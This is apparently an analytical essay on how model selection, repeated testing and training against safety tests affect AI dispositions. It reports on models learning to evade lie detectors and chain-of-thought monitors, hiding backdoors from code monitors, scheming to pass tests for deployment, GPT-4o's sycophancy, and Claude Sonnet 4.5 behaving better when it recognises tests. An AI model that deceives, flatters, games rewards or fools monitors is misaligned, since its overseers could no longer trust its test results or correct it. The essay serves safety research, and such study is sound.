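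In the strictest version of the account, each training example acts as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose a model initially gives odds of 1 to 999 that the Assistant is a malicious programmer, and such a programmer is twice as likely as an ordinary one to produce each insecure answer. Ten examples multiply the odds by 1,024, making them about even, and twenty make them about 1,000 to 1. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it shows how a little training could have a broad effect, because choosing a malicious programmer from a thousand existing characters takes far less information than building one from nothing.

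If the account is right, most of the bad candidates a developer could reach would resemble characters people have written about. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behavior to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. Bad candidates would then be easier to reach than the five premises suggest, and also easier to recognize.

It is unclear how much of a model's behavior this account covers. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the account, holds that post-training works "roughly within the space of existing personas", but expresses less confidence that this will remain true as post-training grows. The evidence on whether post-training teaches anything new is mixed. Language models have struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain new abilities.

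### How much one run differs from another

Training can leave important behavior to chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images, but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images, where average accuracy was 19.7%. They called this underspecification, meaning that many different models do equally well on the ordinary test, and arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one the developer gets.

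They also made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. All the versions were about equally accurate. In sentences about professions, however, some versions' gender associations matched employment statistics much more closely than others', with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7. The strength of this gender association correlated with accuracy at only 0.21. By the breeders' formula, keeping the most accurate of 16 such models would therefore shift the association by only about 0.4 standard deviations.

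Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared models on a measure closer to safety: their vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a harmful request past a model's refusals. The researchers started with language models of about a billion weights, pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds each. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which made 150 models. Each model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For pairs of models, the researchers correlated how often each prompt succeeded, after correcting for random variation in the answers.

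| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data and pretraining seed, but separate runs | 0.844 |
| Data only | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor pretraining run | 0.779 |

The 0.844 correlation comes from a single dataset, on which models that shared only data correlated at 0.814. Repeating a run with its original seed therefore produced a model almost as different as a new seed did. A seed doesn't fully determine a candidate because calculations on graphics chips vary slightly each time, and those variations add up over a long run.

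The models differed less in how often jailbreaks succeeded overall, so by this measure, picking among seeds would do little to change how readily a model refuses. The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety-training seed for 19%. With the data fixed, a model's rate typically differed by 3.4 percentage points from the average, which was 53% as scored by the automatic judge. Even with a perfect test, keeping the best of 16 models would therefore lower the rate by only about 6 points. A large developer usually pretrains once and varies only what comes afterward, which would reduce the improvement to less than 4 points.

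Runs can differ more when training pushes a model toward misbehavior. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models to write insecure code, with two seeds each. Two models became broadly misaligned on both seeds, and three on only one. Some of this contrast depends on where the statistical cutoff fell. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 counted as unaffected on a seed where it scored 1.34 points worse than its control on a ten-point scale, while Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with a smaller difference of 1.02 points.

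The choice of checkpoint mattered more clearly. Each run had about eight, so picking one took at most three bits. In five of the seven misaligned runs, an earlier checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the coding task without showing significant misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein could identify these checkpoints because they tested for misalignment directly, by having models complete 240 neutral sentences. A developer who looked only at the coding score would usually have kept a later, misaligned checkpoint. However, the researchers used the same sentences to choose the checkpoints and to declare them safe, so some may be more misaligned than the test showed.

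*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast between skill and disposition. The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a 120-billion-parameter model for dangerous advice and, in some runs, also for following formatting instructions. Instruction-following improved steadily and about equally in every run. Misalignment appeared at very different times, and in several set-ups it spread outside the training context on some seeds but not others. Some of this difference may be timing, because the researchers stopped every run after the same number of steps. A developer who compared these candidates by skill alone would have seen little difference between them.

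Other experiments have found that a single run can give the wrong impression of a training method. *Why2Speak* (2026) measured how strongly a model's actions depended on its written reasoning, and three runs with the same reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), one method lowered the rate of reward hacking by an average of 27.7 percentage points, but it rose in about a fifth of runs. By contrast, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that the random seed changed only the size of the effect. In its most variable case, harmfulness ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across identically trained models, but fine-tuning made every model more harmful than the original.

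### When the test misses a real difference

Candidates can also differ in ways that no current test shows. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, took one partly pretrained model and continued training copies of it on different kinds of text. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on safety material that included harmful requests, unsafe drafts and critiques of them. This extra text was about 1% of what the model had already been trained on.

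After identical supervised fine-tuning, the two copies scored within about a point of each other on refusal, instruction-following and general ability, so a developer would have had almost no basis for choosing between them. The researchers then trained both further on the same pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points, and the safety copy's fell by 24.0.

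The models respond differently to further training, which would matter to a developer choosing one as the starting point for the next stage. A developer who kept the web copy because it scored a fraction higher would later have lost about eight points of refusal. The test would not have selected for that loss, since it gave no information about it. The effect shrank to almost nothing when the extra text made up a much smaller share of pretraining.

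### The case that selection has too little to work with

The same experiments support a more skeptical view of the outer loop. Chang and colleagues found that two rounds of safety training on the same pretrained model produced nearly identical weaknesses. Lu and colleagues similarly found that the loss of refusal varied by less than a point across seeds for each copy. If a developer's candidates all descend from one pretraining run, they may share most of their dispositions, including the bad ones. Selection would then have little effect, and a developer trying to explain a model's misbehavior should look at the data and rewards.

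In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow fine-tuning task, hoping to find a model that had learned the task equally well but was better aligned in general. They found no strong example. They could also predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand, which suggests that much of the outcome was already settled.

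But the outer loop selects among recipes as well as seeds, and small differences between recipes can matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few well-behaved examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but much of that effect depended on the length of the example answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. A developer choosing between two such datasets might not know that answer length was the difference that mattered.

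Models with weights close to a pretrained model's also vary in which tasks they do well. When Gan and Isola added random noise to a model's weights, individual changes tended to improve performance on some tasks and worsen it on others. Dufour and colleagues recovered much of the improvement by changing a single block of the network. It is an open question whether noise varies dispositions to a comparable degree.

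A separate objection is that a complex hidden goal contains more information than selection can supply. Suppose describing the goal takes 200 characters, or about 200 bits at one bit per character. If nothing in training favored it over any other goal of that length, about one run in 2^200 would arrive at it. Ten bits of selection would barely help, and even 100 would fall far short.

The objection is strong against a goal that training would have to create from scratch, but much weaker against one that already appears in the model's training data. Marks and colleagues started a response for Claude Opus 4 with a few words about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it by giving the goal as making paperclips. That goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and they consider it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged it. A few words were enough to elicit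 a goal that would take many more to describe. But completing a sentence about a goal is very different from being disposed to pursue it, and the example doesn't show how many bits it would take to produce that disposition.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a way to estimate how much usable information training stores in a model's weights. It counts the bits needed to encode the training answers using the model's predictions as it learns, then subtracts the bits needed using the finished model's predictions. The method is meant to distinguish drawing out something a model already had from teaching it something new. Researchers could apply it to a fine-tuning run that produces a hidden goal to see whether the run stored closer to ten bits or ten million.

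### What to measure

A developer could also learn whether selection matters for a particular disposition by comparing models' results on release tests with their behavior outside those tests, as proposed earlier for safety tests. The developer could adapt Chang and colleagues' design and train perhaps 100 models, using several pretraining runs and several recipes. Behavior outside the release tests should be measured in realistic situations that the models can't easily recognize as tests, and these measurements should not influence training or release decisions.

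Repeating the outside measurements on the same model would show how much of the variation is noise. The remaining variation is σ, the real difference between candidates. Comparing the outside measurements with the release test scores would give *r*. The developer could then draw random groups of 16 models, pick the top scorer on the release test from each, and compare its disposition with the group average. If σ is 5 percentage points and *r* is 0.5, the formula predicts a shift of about 4.4 points. A shift near zero would suggest that candidates share their dispositions (σ near zero) or that the test is unrelated to them (*r* near zero). Comparing results within and between recipes would show whether the developer's choice of seed or of recipe matters more.

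Comparisons have to count each training run as one data point, because even a thousand answers from one model are evidence about only that model. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) points out that treating each evaluation sample as a separate data point can understate how much runs differ.

Even 100 runs would mostly measure ordinary variation. The developer would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand type even once. That many short fine-tuning runs might be feasible on a small model, but pretraining takes much more computation. In an earlier experiment that Chang and colleagues cite, each of ten pretraining runs for a 7-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU hours. A developer could therefore show fairly soon that selection barely changes the typical candidate, but would not have tested the rare edge case in the fifth premise.

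## Discarding failed models compared with training against the test

A developer whose model fails a safety test can discard the model and train another, or add the test to training and penalize failure. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that a model that passes can be much more likely to be aligned (to have the dispositions its developers want) under one approach than under the other.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an essay on which tests developers should use in training, summarizes his example. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) Developers have a list of training ideas, 90% of which produce a misaligned model. Their test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. If they try ideas at random and discard every model that fails, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they penalize failure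 during training instead, the chance may stay near 10%.

### Where the 50% comes from

Imagine that the developers train 1,000 models this way. About 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. Half of the 180 passing models are therefore aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds after passing = odds before × likelihood ratio

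Before the test, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9. An aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so the odds for a model that passes are 9 to 9, or even.

If the draws are independent, the number of earlier failures doesn't affect the chance that a passing model is aligned. Each attempt has a 9% chance of producing an aligned model that passes and a 9% chance of producing a misaligned model that passes, so a model that passes on the fortieth attempt is as likely to be aligned as one that passes on the first. Finding a passing model takes 5.6 attempts on average and amounts to about 2.5 bits of selection, however many attempts it takes. This assumes that the developers take the first model that scores above a fixed threshold, because picking the highest-scoring model can favor extreme errors.

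The 50% depends heavily on the starting numbers. Suppose only 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones. Discarding failures then raises the odds of alignment from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99, a chance of about 2%, so the model the developers keep is still almost certainly misaligned.

More tests would help. Six tests of this quality with independent errors would multiply the odds by 64 and raise the chance to 39%. Tests that miss the same kinds of misalignment would add much less.

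### Why the 10% is a judgment about gradient descent

The lower figure assumes that the test is easy to get around. In the example, every model that fails, aligned or misaligned, has a neighbor with almost the same weights that passes and has the same alignment. Moving to that neighbor is the smallest change that avoids a penalty for failing. If gradient descent always makes this change, every model passes, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and the chance of alignment stays at 10%. Discarding a failed model doesn't change its weights, so it can't turn the model into a passing neighbor.

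Suppose someone wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker, so she stops strangers on the street and asks them to translate a sentence. The first to succeed probably speaks French. But if she had first put up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, anyone could have looked up the translation before reaching her, and a correct answer would be almost no evidence that they speak French.

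Bayes' rule can't show that gradient descent will behave like the people who read the poster. A penalty applied from the start of training might steer the model away from misalignment before it develops a disposition that would fail the test and that it could learn to disguise. The outcome depends on what else training rewards and on which changes are easiest to learn.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, showed that training with a lie detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector. They mainly used a Llama model with 8 billion weights and gave it questions that encouraged lying. In one, an executive asks whether anything unusual has happened with an app, and the model's instructions mention that the app recommended unsuitable content to children. A lie detector that read the model's internal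 activity helped label the training examples. An undetected lie scored 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it for reinforcement learning.

The trained model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when the detector caught 57%. At the 57% catch rate, an ordinary lie earns 0.29 points on average, much less than the truth. The model still gained by lying because it had learned to write lies that the detector missed, much as the neighbor argument predicts.

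Other training choices also mattered. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty for drifting away from the starting model brought lying down toward zero, while a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. Training on fixed pairs of answers, rather than on answers the model generated itself, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave started with models that were already fairly honest, which probably made the good outcomes easier to reach. Given their results, 10% is a reasonable guess for a weak test and a model with plenty of room to explore, but it is too pessimistic as a general rule.

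Several monitors may also be harder to fool than one. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. The model used its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors when the monitor saw only the code, and to argue that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. Reasoning no longer helped it succeed when it had to get past both monitors. The essay takes this as some evidence that training against varied monitors can be safe, but advises developers to check each case.

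### When attempts share their flaws

Real training ideas tend to succeed or fail together, because they come from the same researchers, who share assumptions, and because developers often apply them to the same pretrained model. If alignment is easier than expected, many of the ideas may work, and if it is harder, perhaps almost none will. Each failure is therefore evidence about all the remaining ideas.

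Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, in which case 19% of ideas work, or hard, in which case 1% do. The average is still 10%, and the test is as good as before. The table gives the chance that the first passing model is aligned.

| Failures before the first pass | Independent ideas | Ideas with a shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 38% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% |
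| 20 | 50% | 12% |

After 20 failures, alignment is probably hard, and a model that then passes is probably misaligned. If developers commit in advance to continuing until a model passes, their chance of ending up with an aligned one is 38%, averaged over the possibilities that alignment is hard and that it is easy. They would do better to limit the number of attempts. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), a plan for catching and correcting misalignment in early human-level systems, includes a rule of this kind. It says that if attempts keep failing in consistent ways, developers should change plans and explain as well as they can why alignment looks difficult.

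In the extreme case, every attempt produces the same disposition, so only luck in testing determines which attempts pass. A misaligned model passes one time in ten, so some attempt will eventually pass whether the shared disposition is good or bad. The chance of alignment falls back to 10%, the same as in the pessimistic account of training on the test. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that repeating safety training with a new seed may come fairly close to this extreme.

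Correlation between models from the same idea can help developers who track which idea produced each result. If one idea's models keep failing, developers can drop the idea. If all of an idea's models share a disposition and the test's errors are independent, two passes raise the chance of alignment to 90%. But if models with a particular kind of misalignment always pass the test, the second pass adds no evidence of alignment.

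### When training on the test helps

One reply to MacDermott's argument, consistent with Bayes' rule, is that training can change both the prior odds of alignment and the test's likelihood ratio. Training may make the test less informative while making aligned models more common. A model that passes is then more likely to be aligned if training raises the prior odds by a larger factor than it lowers the likelihood ratio.

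Suppose that training on the test raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 40%, but also raises the share of misaligned models that pass from 10% to 30%. Aligned models still pass 90% of the time, so the likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 3. Passing the test then raises the odds that a model is aligned from 4:6 to 2:1. This is a 67% chance, compared with 50% when developers only discard failed models.

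If training instead raises the share of aligned models only to 20%, and 60% of misaligned models learn to pass, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.5 and a passing model has a 27% chance of being aligned. The developers might easily think things had improved, because 66% of their models now pass, compared with 18% when they only discarded failures.

The number of attempts matters too. In the original example, a company that can afford three full training runs has a 55% chance that all three fail. A model that fails has only a 1.2% chance of being aligned, so releasing one would be very risky. In the favorable case above, the chance that all three fail is only about 10%. A company with a small budget may therefore reasonably train on a test that a company with unlimited attempts would save for the end.

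Timing could also make the favorable case more likely. If dispositions settle early and then persist, developers might use a simple test on a model that is too weak to fool it, then keep the model aligned as it becomes more capable. Any misaligned model might be able to pass that test by the end of training, but the early testing could make such models less common. This argument depends on dispositions surviving a great deal of later training, and the reply gives no evidence that they do.

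There is evidence that training for good behavior can carry over to tests that developers didn't train on. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and the model also improved on independent evaluations with different tasks and grading methods. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* instead trained a model on documents meant to shape its expectations about how AI systems behave. This affected behavior close to the training material but made no detectable difference in realistic tests of agents.

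In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe a case closer to the unfavorable one. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which makes models broadly misaligned, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models could look aligned on standard questions yet still misbehave when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure code. When they mixed the two kinds of data instead, even a GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions, but the rate rose to 25.0% with the coding format.

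The chat examples did some good, since such methods also tended to reduce misbehavior on prompts with the coding format. But they improved the results on the standard questions far more than they improved the model. Dubiński and colleagues could detect this only because they had guessed which features of the prompt would bring the misbehavior back.

### From discarding to training

Developers usually do something between simply discarding a failed model and training on the test. The important differences are where test information enters the process and how much of it reaches the weights.

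With pure discarding, developers use the test result only to decide whether to keep a finished model. They come up with the next idea as they would have without the result.

In Anthropic's bumpers plan, developers audit the model several times during fine-tuning. When they see a warning sign, they look for its cause, rewind training and try again with a change. The cause might be a faulty reward or a batch of badly labeled data. A change that fixes the real cause makes training more likely to produce an aligned model, but one that removes only the visible symptom may make the audit less useful.

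Anthropic acknowledges that each round puts some selection pressure on the audits. It thinks developers with many different, well-made audits could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without seriously weakening them. With only two or three audits, a handful of rounds could be enough to produce a model that evades them. Anthropic offers these as rough guesses and says any estimate depends on how likely misalignment was to begin with.

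Developers can tune training settings on the test score by trying several learning rates and data mixtures, then concentrating the next round around the ones that score best. The weights never receive a gradient from the test, but each round's scores influence the settings used to train the next models. Supporters of discarding failed models concede that ordinary validation works this way and can overfit, though in their experience it overfits much less than training against the test does. Anthropic tuned methods for fixing ten kinds of misbehavior this way, and the best ones also worked on a benchmark kept out of the tuning.

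When developers write new training examples based on a failed test, gradient descent acts directly on information about the test. The closer the examples are to the test, the more easily the model can learn to handle only that situation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that examples closely resembling a test lowered measured misbehavior without improving results on separate audits, while less similar examples improved both. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore suggests having a language model describe the fault in general terms, then training on a principle that covers that whole class of faults.

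Developers can also discard individual attempts that a detector flags during a training run, so that the model never learns from them. This is much closer to training against the test than to discarding failed models, because the detector determines which attempts shape the weights. Bad behavior that it misses stays in the training data and may be reinforced.

When developers train against a test, the test result is part of the reward, and information about the test can affect every update. OpenAI tried this with a monitor that read a model's chain of thought for signs of reward hacking. The model learned to keep hacking without making its intentions obvious in its reasoning. But the monitor couldn't see the model's actions, and one critic argues that this made hiding the intention easier than solving the task honestly.

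Developers can also train against a test by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier, much smaller error also exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning. Developers read this reasoning partly to find out whether a model intends to misbehave, and it is less informative if training has rewarded reasoning that looks good. It is unclear how much the errors changed the models. Redwood's Ryan suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but he thinks this is mainly due to other features of their training.

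Redwood Research thinks inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward function received would probably have revealed the larger error. If 8% of samples showed the error, the chance of missing it in 100 random samples would be about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error affected fewer than one sample in 10,000, so the same inspection would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it. For errors that rare, developers could change the reasoning in many recorded attempts, leave everything else the same, and check whether the reward changes.

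## Which dispositions survive repeated testing

Different dispositions could lead a model to pass the same tests. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a way to work out which ones training and testing tend to keep. Its central idea is that a disposition spreads to the extent that the behavior it causes gets it selected.

### How a tendency gets itself kept

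In Mallen and Shlegeris's account, reinforcement learning strengthens computations inside a model that make rewarded actions more likely. They call a computation a motivation if it favors whatever actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. The term describes only behavior, so a "reward-seeker" is a model that acts as if it were pursuing reward, regardless of how its network works internally.

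In the main example, a coding agent earns reward for each test it passes, plus a score from a reward model. The reward determines which tendencies gain influence, and those tendencies then affect what the agent does after deployment. A motivation gains influence if acting on it also raises the reward. An agent that just wants to write correct code scores fairly well, but it loses reward whenever a test is faulty. An agent that wants a high number in the reward log also scores well, as long as passing tests is its best way to get one. If it learns to edit the log, the edits don't raise the reward used in training.

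Three kinds of agent could earn maximum reward. A reward-seeker aims at reward directly. A schemer aims at something that comes after deployment, such as making as many paperclips as possible in the long run, and earns reward so that training leaves it with influence. A kludge has no overall aim, but its narrower habits, such as pleasing the reward model and gaming faulty tests, together earn full reward. All three would behave alike in training. After deployment, the schemer would probably try to gain power, while the kludge might carry on as before. When the reward is flawed, an agent that does what its developers intend earns slightly less than the other three.

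### What testing adds

Developers also test the finished model before deciding whether to keep it, and this changes which dispositions do best. In what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, developers truthfully offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker takes the offer, even if it knows the developers will then try to remove the tendency. A model that wants to be deployed turns the offer down, because accepting would expose it.

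| Disposition | Training with a flawed reward | Honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Does what developers intend | Loses some reward | Passes |
| Seeks reward | Earns full reward | Fails |
| Kludge of habits | Earns full reward | Fails if the offer triggers a bad habit |
| Wants to be deployed | Earns full reward | Passes if it understands the situation |

Suppose that 60% of a developer's candidates do what the developer intends, 39% seek reward and 1% want to be deployed for reasons of their own. A test that removes all the reward-seekers and no other candidates raises the intended share to 98.4%, but it also raises the deployment-seekers' share to 1.6%. The test greatly improves the pool, but the ratio of intended candidates to deployment-seekers is still 60 to 1.

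Repeated testing changes those odds if one kind of model fails more often than the other. Suppose a candidate must pass 20 tests, and an intended model has a 10% chance of making an innocent mistake on each. Only 12% of intended models pass all 20. If deployment-seekers never fail, the odds fall from 60 to 1 to about 7 to 1. If deployment-seekers misjudge the situation and give themselves away on 20% of the tests, the odds rise to about 630 to 1. A long series of tests therefore strongly favors whichever disposition makes fewer visible mistakes, even when the difference on each test is small.

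Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a schemer might risk its deployment by trying to copy its own weights to another computer or by doing poor work on safety research. It might also mistake a trap for a real opportunity. A model whose final goal is deployment has less reason to take such risks.

Developers who train models on situations that resemble their tests may also create a disposition to pass those tests, even if none of the original candidates was a schemer.

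### A simulated population of models

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, modeled repeated testing as evolution. Each simulated model is a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for how good it looks on the alignment test and another for how much good it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but does harm. Models with higher test scores leave more copies in the next generation. Eicher ran each setting 50 times in most of the simulations.

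In the simplest version, both numbers follow bell curves with correlation ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

Before selection, the deceptive share is 25% when test score and true value are uncorrelated, about 10% when their correlation is 0.8, and zero when it is one. After selection, the deceptive share averaged 34.7% at a correlation of zero and zero at a correlation of one. Average true value rose from −0.03 to 0.40 across the same range. The final test score stayed between about 0.39 and 0.43 throughout, so it was almost no help in telling whether selection had produced good models or useless ones.

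Stronger selection made the population settle sooner but barely changed the final deceptive share, which stayed between 19% and 21%. These models only inherited existing sets of beliefs, so selection soon had no variety left to act on. In a version with a different mix of beliefs, Eicher also let new beliefs enter by mutation. At the same selection strength, the final test score was 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without it. Even with mutation, average true value stayed slightly below zero.

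That version drew beliefs from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. In a run without mutation where the deceptive cluster supplied only 10% of the beliefs, deceptive beliefs ended up as 32% of the total. Part of that share comes from how the paper counts. The values of neutral beliefs vary around an average just above zero, so some of these beliefs do harm while looking good, and the paper counts them as deceptive from the start. The deceptive cluster also scores exactly as well on the test as the benign one, on average, so the test can remove neutral beliefs but cannot favor benign ones over deceptive ones.

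Eicher also tried improving the tests. Rewriting questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when it was the only change. Steadily improving the evaluator's ability to judge true value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Combining both changes with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised true value without lowering scores.

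The simulation's results apply only loosely to trained networks. Its beliefs act independently and their effects add up, whereas a network's dispositions share the same weights. The simulated models inherit beliefs by copying, while most of what a real model learns comes from gradient descent. The simulated models also can't recognize a test, so a "deceptive" belief is just an error in the score that happens to accompany harm. The simulation illustrates how a population can keep the same score while its true value varies widely. It can't show how common harmful dispositions are among real candidates, because Eicher chose the clusters that determine the answer.

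### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI provided a real example in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

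OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a sycophantic model got through testing. For each update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and evaluates the result. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

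The combined model then did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new model with those of users given the old one. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favorable results, and it released the model.

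A tendency to please users earned reward in training and then helped the model pass the A/B test, since both measured whether people liked its answers. Because they shared this flaw, the A/B test did little to catch what training had wrongly rewarded. The model could pass without detecting that it was being tested, since it flattered the ordinary users in the test just as it later flattered everyone else.

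This supports part of the selection argument. Developers favored a model because of a disposition they didn't want, and their test results encouraged the choice. But finding such a model didn't require a long search, because a reward based on approval makes flattery easy to reach, much as rewarding passed tests encouraged the imaginary coding agent to edit the tests. OpenAI doesn't say how many versions it compared, so nobody outside the company can estimate how many bits selection contributed.

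The case also shows iteration working, although late. Real use exposed the fault within days, and OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising to block launches over behavior problems even when A/B results look good. This kind of correction requires that many users encounter the fault and can recognize it. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the company had many chances to notice the problem.

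### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and recognizing tests

Claude Sonnet 4.5 may behave well partly because it recognizes tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which Anthropic published with the model in 2025, reports that it scored more than 50% better than Claude Sonnet 4 on the company's main measure of misaligned behavior. In about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, the model also remarked that the scenario was suspicious or declined to go along for that reason.

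Two outside groups also found that the model mentioned being tested more often than earlier models did. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, it raised the possibility of an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked it directly to tell evaluations from real use, it did no better than earlier models, so its ability to recognize tests may have changed less than how readily it thought about them. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found unambiguous references to testing in 58% of cases, up from 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

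Anthropic suspects that expanding its safety training to cover behavior similar to what some of the tests measure was the cause. Consistent with this, the model remarked on being tested more often as training progressed, and many of these remarks appeared in training tasks built around high-stakes ethical choices. Internal activity patterns associated with fake or suspicious content also grew stronger on such scenarios between an early checkpoint and the final model.

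The comparison between tests supports the explanation less clearly. The model mentioned testing in over 80% of a set of scenarios very similar to its training data, but it also did so in all of the research-sabotage scenarios tried and in only 10% of those about financial crime. Anthropic didn't check the explanation directly by retraining the model without the suspected data. The explanation is more plausible because Leike described a dataset having this effect on Opus 4.5 during development.

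Anthropic suppressed the model's awareness of being tested to find out how much that awareness mattered. Researchers found 14 directions in the network's internal activity that seemed related to tests or fiction, then pushed the activity the opposite way while the model worked.

| Scenarios | Harmful actions normally | Highest rate with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to training data (100 prompts) | 0% | 8–9% |
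| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crime | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 4 acted harmfully in about 11% of the first set and over 40% of the second. At face value, awareness could explain up to four-fifths of the improvement on the scenarios most like the training data, but only a small part of it on research sabotage. Suppressing ten random patterns in the first set produced no harmful actions, so interference in general didn't cause the harmful behavior.

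The highest rates may overstate the effect. Anthropic tuned the strength of the suppression to make its effects visible, and picking the largest of 14 results favors those inflated by chance. Suppression could also have impaired the model's reasoning about ethics. But it may have left some awareness in place, in which case the true effect could be larger.

When its awareness of being tested was suppressed, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and it didn't reveal a hidden goal of its own. In one audit, it trained a system on real user data marked "Do Not Use", while acknowledging that this broke the rules. Anthropic suggests that recognizing a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. If so, the model would be closer to a kludge that is habitually more careful in tests than to a model seeking deployment.

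Some of the improvement appears to be real. Anthropic found no significant difference between how the model behaved in tests and in early trial use. *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, an outside commentary, adds that the model improved in situations that could easily arise in real use and that it had no way to identify as tests. But trial use rarely includes the extreme situations that the contrived tests imitate, so it is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in them.

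### Measuring awareness in later models

Developers have since found the problem in other models. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* reports that a training method reduced scheming in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini about 30-fold while their awareness of their situation increased. In a passage quoted by the software developer Willison, Anthropic says it chose not to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios. The model had often said that it was in a test, and Anthropic suspected that it knew even when it didn't say so.

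Counting such remarks is the easiest way to measure awareness, but it misses awareness that a model doesn't mention. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research asks, if a model mentions testing in 20% of results, how far to trust the other 80% of them. OpenAI studies a broader category it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about oversight or feedback outside the scenario. It warns that this reasoning may not stay legible as training continues.

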